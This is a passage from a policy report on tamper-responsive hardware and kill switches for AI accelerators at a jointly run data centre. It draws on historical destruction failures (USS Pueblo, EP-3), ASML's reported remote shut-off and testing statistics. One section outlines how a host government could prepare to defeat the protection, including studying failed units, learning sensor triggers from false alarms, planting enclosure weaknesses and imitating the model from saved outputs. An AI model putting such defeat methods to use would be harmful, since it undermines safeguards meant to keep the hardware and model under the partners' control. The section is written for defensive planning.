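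This objection is very strong against a remote destruct command, because one flaw shared by the five governments' keys could destroy the whole site. A self-contained response avoids that danger, but a buyer can't confirm from the outside that a chip has no hidden receiver, and China's regulator was unlikely to trust a manufacturer's assurance. An open design and destructive checks on a random sample of chips would help. It would also help to restrict the feature to data-centre products for sites whose owners had asked for it, because a false alarm in an air-traffic radar could endanger lives.

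Buyers also object that the host loses the accelerators that false alarms destroy, while the protection benefits its partners. With losses of 0.1% of the hardware a year, the partners could easily agree to share the cost. They would find it harder to agree on who was at fault after a rack destroyed itself, because the tamper response would have erased much of the evidence.

NVIDIA has since accepted much more monitoring of its chips, but it has not changed its position on disabling them. In December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data-centre operators track the condition of their GPUs. The software can read data from the chips but can't change how they work, and the announcement repeated that the chips contain no kill switches. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company went further on 30 November 2026 and will require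 companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing to run its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, to combat smuggling.

NVIDIA may also be more willing to accept mandatory tracking than its trade association. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act, a US bill to verify the location of advanced chips, and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that NVIDIA's staff had told him they could track chips, though never in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

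On 3 December 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the government sets policy and the company's responsibility is "to comply fully". *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling and does not mention kill switches. NVIDIA might therefore build a tamper response if Congress required one, but the testimony does not withdraw its objection of August 2025.

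### Shutdowns that a government orders

Several US proposals in 2026 use "kill switch" for something quite different from tamper response. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines a kill switch as a way to rapidly stop a process that seems to be contributing to a harmful event, like the emergency systems that halt a refinery. Some of the proposals would let officials order its use.

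A bipartisan bill would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to slow or shut down an AI model, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, exempts incidents during deliberate security testing, and sets fines of up to $20 million a day.

| | Tamper response | Government-ordered shutdown |
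|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop a holder from using or copying what it has seized | Stop an AI system that is causing harm |
| Who or what decides | A sensor inside the enclosure | An official |
| Who carries it out | The device, against the holder's wishes | Usually a company that obeys the order |
| Effect on the hardware | Possibly permanent | Normally none |

A shutdown order depends heavily on the company answering to US courts. After 26 days, the fines would equal the price of the example site's accelerators, which should persuade most companies to comply, but a foreign government that had seized the site would ignore the fines.

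Feldgoise and colleagues stress that an intervention can affect one chip or a whole data centre, and that broader interventions do more collateral damage. They want officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. Permanent destruction would rarely qualify, since the same accelerators could safely run another model the next day. Connecting a shutdown order to the tamper response would also create the remote trigger that the flexHEG design excludes. If the accelerators already need licences, officials can stop a site by ordering the issuer not to renew them.

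## Judging whether a seizure would really end in destruction

Before the four partners rely on a tamper response, they need good reason to believe that it will fire when the host attacks the hardware and that whatever is left will be of little use. The host will judge both for itself before deciding whether to seize the hardware, so evidence that convinces the host may also deter it. Direct evidence is scarce because few people have had to destroy sensitive equipment while an adversary closed in. Two American military crews had to do so with only hand tools, and much of what they meant to destroy survived.

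### The capture of the USS Pueblo

North Korea captured the Pueblo, a US Navy intelligence ship, on 23 January 1968. The ship carried ten cipher machines of four types, three kits of spare parts, seven maintenance manuals and several months of keys. According to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), the crew had about 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines. They used sledgehammers, a fire axe and smaller hammers, but the room was too crowded to swing the larger tools properly. They mostly knocked components off circuit boards and left the pieces on the deck.

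The crew threw a few circuit boards through a porthole but no complete machine. Nobody touched the three kits of spare parts, two of which were under the desk where the crew was still communicating with its base. The NSA thought it highly probable that North Korea could use the surviving boards and spares to assemble at least one working machine for each of three of the four types.

The crew of the USS Pueblo destroyed documents effectively for only 10 to 15 minutes, and stopped when North Korean fire wounded several men, one of them fatally. Nobody knew for certain which documents had burned, so NSA had to assume that North Korea had nearly all of them. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) cites NSA assessments that up to 80% of the 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment were compromised, and that only 5% of the electronic gear was beyond repair.

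NSA praised the crew's effort but faulted their preparation. Nobody had practised emergency destruction, and the ship was carrying old keys that the crew should already have destroyed. NSA concluded that the damage to US cryptography would have been negligible if the crew had been drilled and the ship had carried only authorised material. A court of inquiry recommended courts-martial for two officers, partly for failing to train their men in emergency destruction, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

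The United States had a second safeguard, because the machines could not decrypt messages without keys that changed daily. The day after the capture, the main users of the compromised keys received orders to stop using them. According to an NSA account of the aftermath, the standard thinking was that adversaries would occasionally capture the machines, so the changing keys had to keep messages secure. But the National Security Archive points out that NSA did not know in 1968 that a spy ring was supplying the Soviet Union with those keys. DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)* dates the ring, led by the Navy radioman John Walker, from December 1967 to 1985.

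The five governments could make the same mistake. If they accept a weak tamper response because the host holds only one part of the key, they are relying on the other partners never to help the host.

### The EP-3 at Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an EP-3E, a US Navy surveillance aircraft with 24 people on board. The damaged aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes later, and the crew handed it over about 26 minutes after that. The Navy and NSA's joint investigation report of July 2001, reproduced in The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017), concludes that the crew had enough time to throw all the sensitive material out of the aircraft.

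The EP-3's crew threw out most of the cipher keys and two of the six portable computers on board. The other four reached China, along with software and data for analysing intercepted signals. The crew had hit two of these computers with an axe, thrown one to the floor and stored one undamaged in the galley. The EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team found that the crew had no destruction tools except a dull hatchet about 40 centimetres long. They mostly attacked the fragile displays and controls within reach, and the more important tuners and signal processors survived. Someone battered equipment with the metal box that held the cipher keys. The box sprang open, and the crew lost time gathering up the keys.

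Only one of the 24 crew members had ever taken part in a destruction drill in flight, and eight had received no training. Noise made orders hard to hear. Some of the crew believed the aircraft would ditch in the sea, so they packed classified material into a cabinet instead of throwing it out. The written destruction plan was on board, but nobody consulted it.

The damage to US cipher systems was nevertheless low. Within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced every key that had been on board except a worldwide GPS key. The investigators contrasted the cipher systems with the intelligence equipment, which was protected only if the crew destroyed it in time. They recommended treating that equipment more like cipher machines, with encryption and rapid overwriting, so that losing it would do less damage.

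The same approach would work for the example site's device keys and encrypted drives, but not for the weights in a running accelerator, because nobody can issue a replacement that makes a stolen model useless.

### What an automatic response would have changed

An automatic response would have avoided most of the problems in both cases. It needs no hand tools, starts within milliseconds, acts on the same components every time and keeps working under fire. It also does not depend on anyone predicting whether an aircraft will land or sink. If the EP-3's computers had been built to erase themselves when opened, the crew would not have had to destroy them, provided that the batteries lasted and Chinese engineers found no way to bypass the sensors.

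It would not have destroyed the manuals, notes and spare parts outside the protected equipment, or erased what people knew. North Korean specialists questioned the Pueblo's maintenance technicians closely, and NSA estimated that this saved three to six months of analysis. At the example site, the host already employs the technicians.

Automation can also repeat a flaw in the destruction plan on every device. During the destruction on the EP-3, a digital recorder lost power, which locked a tape of Chinese naval communications inside it. The recorder was returned with the aircraft, but without the tape. If accelerators were programmed to cut their own power before overwriting their memory, all 10,080 would fail in a similar way at once. The partners therefore need to test the whole sequence, including what happens if a step fails halfway.

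### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

Nobody has yet had to carry out the best-known plan for disabling equipment in advanced chip production. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as its source for the plan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is its largest customer for them.

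A fuller version of the story in the Taipei Times (2024) reports that ASML can force a remote shut-off as part of its servicing and updates. ASML had reportedly reassured Dutch officials that the shut-off would work. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TSMC's chairman had told CNN the previous September that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable", but he did not mention a remote shut-off.

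The public reports leave out most of what a partner would want to know, including how quickly the shut-off works, whether it damages anything, whether an invader's engineers could reverse it, and what happens if the invader cuts the connection first. More than two years later, Fortune's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026) still relied on the report from May 2024. It also mentions a US Army journal's proposal to bomb TSMC's factories after an invasion, which would not depend on an internet connection.

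ASML has since said that it automatically detects when a machine loses its connection, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (June 2026) reported these claims from a company document, which also listed 314 EUV machines in use and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. US officials remained sceptical but published no evidence that a machine had reached China. Detecting a lost connection provides tamper evidence, but by then a remote shut-off command may no longer reach the machine.

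Withholding spare parts may be a stronger safeguard than the shut-off. The people who described the shut-off also said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's parts. An invader could cut a cable to block the shut-off but couldn't force ASML to send parts. Accelerators need much less maintenance, so a host that seized them could keep most of them running for years.

| | USS Pueblo, 1968 | EP-3, 2001 | EUV machines in Taiwan, reported 2024 |
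|---|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | Cipher machines, keys and documents | Intelligence computers, keys and documents | Advanced chipmaking machines |
| Who would destroy or disable it | The crew, with hand tools | The crew, with a hatchet and by throwing things out | ASML, remotely |
| Time available | About 30–45 minutes for the machines | About 55 minutes from collision to handover, with a late start | Unknown |
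| What survived | Most of it, including parts for working machines | Four portable computers and many documents | Nobody has used the shut-off, and its effect is unknown |

### What a host can prepare lawfully

The crews had under an hour, but the host of a shared site has years to prepare. Building advanced machinery takes more than an example to copy. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, argue that a captured EUV machine would speed up learning about its components and reveal some design choices, but would not supply the experience, suppliers and maintenance skills needed to build competitive machines. The host at the example site, however, does not have to build an accelerator, only to find one way past the protection on those it already has. Much of the preparation for that breaks no agreement.

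The host can most easily study hardware that nobody is using. About 500 failed accelerators leave the racks each year, or 2,000 over four years. Even if the partners remove them all, the host may be able to buy the same model on the open market, where a hundred would cost about $5.2 million. If other customers' chips have the same enclosure, the host can practise on them without going near the site.

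The host's staff could also learn from repairs. With one scheduled opening per rack per year, they could watch 560 openings in four years, and would learn how the enclosure fits together and what inspectors look at. They would also learn what the sensors respond to by noting what causes false alarms and which knocks raise no alarm.

The host probably also builds the data centre, so it chooses the power supply, cooling and layout, and could leave space for a laboratory close to the racks. If its own companies make part of the enclosure, it could have them build in a weakness before the site opens.

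The host can get some of what it wants without tampering. At the rate in the earlier example, the site's 1,680 copies of the model would produce about 265 terabytes of text a year. If the host kept the answers to its own questions, it could use them to train a model that imitated the shared one. The imitation would probably be worse, but no tamper response could erase it. The host could also buy ordinary accelerators in advance, to use when the others stop working. About 1,000 of them, a tenth of the site's capacity, would cost $52 million.

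The partners can make some of this harder. They can take away failed units, send their own technicians to open the racks, withhold alarm records from the host and refuse to let the host's companies make the enclosure. They can't stop the host government from buying chips or saving answers, so they should include both when they estimate what it would have after a seizure.

### Designing the protection together

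Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how states that distrust one another could come to trust the same hardware. They doubt existing commercial designs would be good enough, because chip companies usually plan for weaker attackers, release products quickly to stay ahead of competitors, and sell to buyers poorly equipped to judge security.

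One option is to adapt open-source projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4, whose designs anyone can inspect. But even an open design may contain a planted weakness that is hard to see. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. They propose that the parties review the design together and justify every choice in it. For example, if nobody can explain why a wire runs close to the edge of the enclosure, the reviewers can insist on moving it.

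Checking that an enclosure works is harder than checking software or a processor's logic. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but no similar proof covers every drill, chemical or temperature that someone might use against an enclosure. Aarne and Petrie therefore think states may need to design the enclosure together from scratch.

Rival blocs that can't cooperate closely enough could each make an enclosure, with one placed inside the other. A weakness that one bloc planted in its own enclosure would not open the other bloc's. Aarne and Petrie accept that duplication would raise costs, for example from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, but do not think that this would rule out the approach.

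If the tamper response requires both enclosures to detect a breach, one planted weakness is enough to prevent the response. If either enclosure can trigger it, a planted weakness does less harm, but a hidden receiver in one enclosure could let that enclosure's maker destroy the hardware remotely, and false alarms would roughly double. Letting either enclosure trigger the response seems better for the example site, provided the host can examine both for receivers.

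Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc make the enclosures for its rival's chips, which gives the maker a strong reason to build them well. At a site with one host, the four partners would make the enclosures. The host would want assurance that the enclosures contained no remote switch, but it would have no chance to plant a weakness in them.

Even if the design is good, the units the factory produces have to match it. Partners could station inspectors at the factory and pick finished units at random, without telling the staff in advance which ones. They would take some apart to compare them with the agreed design, and use others for destructive tests. They should repeat this after delivery, because someone could swap or alter units on the way.

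### Openness and secrecy

Publishing the design of a physical defence helps attackers more than publishing a cipher does. A drawing of an enclosure shows exactly where the sensors are, whereas a published cipher can stay secure as long as its key is secret. Makers of cryptographic coprocessors publish little about their physical defences, and this probably slows attackers down.

At the example site, however, secrecy would mostly keep the design from governments that need to check it. The host is one of the five governments, and it is unlikely to accept hardware that might contain a hidden off-switch unless its own experts can examine the design. If the design were secret, the partners would also have to trust the manufacturer's word that the response works. A host with a few units to cut open could learn most of the layout anyway.

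The Pueblo gives a rough idea of how long secrecy might delay the host. North Korea saved three to six months by questioning technicians. If keeping the design secret delayed the host by the same amount, that would be at most an eighth of an accelerator's four-year working life. The comparison is loose because the technology is completely different, and the delay would matter much less if the host did the research before seizing the site.

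Partners can still keep some details of an open design secret by making them different in every unit. The key is the obvious example, but the exact path of the mesh or the position of some sensors could also vary at random, within limits that everyone has agreed. The host would then learn less about the next enclosure by opening one. The variation would have to be large enough to hinder an attack, and a tool that worked regardless of the sensors' positions would defeat it.

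Openness also lets independent researchers look for weaknesses and report them while the partners still control the site. Too few will do so unless somebody pays them and gives them hardware to work on. Petrie and Aarne include third-party verification among their design requirements, and a published design without money for testing would meet that requirement only nominally.

### How much a destructive test can prove

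The partners can show that accelerators really stop working by attacking a random sample and seeing what is left. If an accelerator's response fails with probability *p*, and tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all succeed is

*(1 − p)^n*

With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row is about 5%. So if 300 tests succeed, the partners can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A worse design could still pass, but only by luck that would occur less than once in 20 such series. To show a rate below 0.1%, they need about ten times as many tests:

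| Tests, all successful | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Compared with the site's 10,080 accelerators | Price of the accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 0.3% | $1.6 million |
| 300 | About 1% | 3% | $16 million |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 30% | $156 million |

If one test failed, the partners would need many more tests, 473 in total to show a failure rate below 1% or about 4,700 to show one below 0.1%. If they changed the design to fix the fault, the earlier successes might no longer count, and they might have to start again.

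For disabling chips, the 3,000 tests are hard to justify. If the failure rate is 1%, the host keeps about 101 accelerators, and if it is 0.1%, about 10. Buying the other 91 would cost the host about $4.7 million, but the extra 2,700 tests would cost the partners $140 million. The extra tests would be worthwhile only if the partners valued keeping each accelerator from the host at about $1.5 million, some 30 times its price. Erasing the weights has to be much more reliable than disabling the chips, but testing the erasure damages nothing.

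Testers can save money by testing most of the disabling mechanism without destroying chips. For example, they could replace the antifuses with a harmless circuit that records whether the right voltage arrived. They could then test the sensors, trigger and power supply as often as they liked, and destroy chips only to show that the voltage ruins them. But a real attack might interfere with the connection between those parts and the antifuses, so some tests still have to cover the whole mechanism at once.

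Old accelerators that have failed for other reasons could provide cheap samples. Testing a dead chip can show that its antifuses switched, but not that a working chip would have stopped. Tests on new units also reveal little about capacitors and batteries that have spent three years in a hot rack. The partners could therefore remove 75 working accelerators at random each year for testing. This would cost about $4 million a year and provide 300 samples over four years, but one year's results would rule out only a failure rate above about 4%.

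Both sides should help choose the units. If only the host chose, it could offer units it knew to be sound and leave out any it had altered. If only the partners chose, the host might suspect them of picking units that would fail badly. A public random draw from the full list of serial numbers would address both concerns, as long as the host had to produce the units drawn.

Individual tests don't reveal faults that affect a whole rack, such as a shared power supply that cannot switch all 72 chips at the same time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of racks have such a fault, the partners would have to destroy 29 racks in a row without a failure, at a cost of about $109 million. Testing every rack with harmless circuits during its annual opening would be more sensible. As with the other settings, three governments should have to approve any switch to this test mode.

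### Attacks that nobody tested

Successful tests show only how the response behaves under the attacks tested. Testers who attack with a drill 3,000 times at room temperature learn very little about how the response would handle a chilled enclosure, a different tool, or a power interruption at a critical moment. And once the host finds a way to prevent the response, it can use that method on every accelerator, so the failure rate may jump from the measured 0.1% to 100%.

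To solve this, the partners need people who try to invent new attacks, rather than more tests of the same kind. They should judge the results by the effort these people spent, not by the number of chips destroyed. Suppose 20 skilled attackers work for a year and find no way to stop the response. If every person-year of work had the same chance of success, their failure would rule out with 95% confidence any weakness that takes less than about seven person-years to find on average. A host with 200 specialists could put in seven person-years in under two weeks.

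That calculation is crude, because finding some weaknesses takes a rare insight or an expensive machine, and adding staff may not help. But it shows how far a respectable test programme can fall short of a government's effort. The partners could narrow the gap by hiring several teams that do not share ideas with each other, giving them the full design, and paying a large reward for any method that works. The teams should include people who have opened cryptographic coprocessors, since the enclosure's designers tend to repeat their own assumptions.

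The partners also need to agree in advance on what they will do if a team succeeds. They can immediately withhold their parts of the key and let the accelerators' licences expire, which protects the model while they look for a fix. If new firmware fixes the flaw, the site might be running again within weeks. If the flaw is in the silicon, Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to four years for a hardware change suggests a much longer wait, and the partners would have to choose between leaving 10,080 accelerators idle and running a less valuable model on them.
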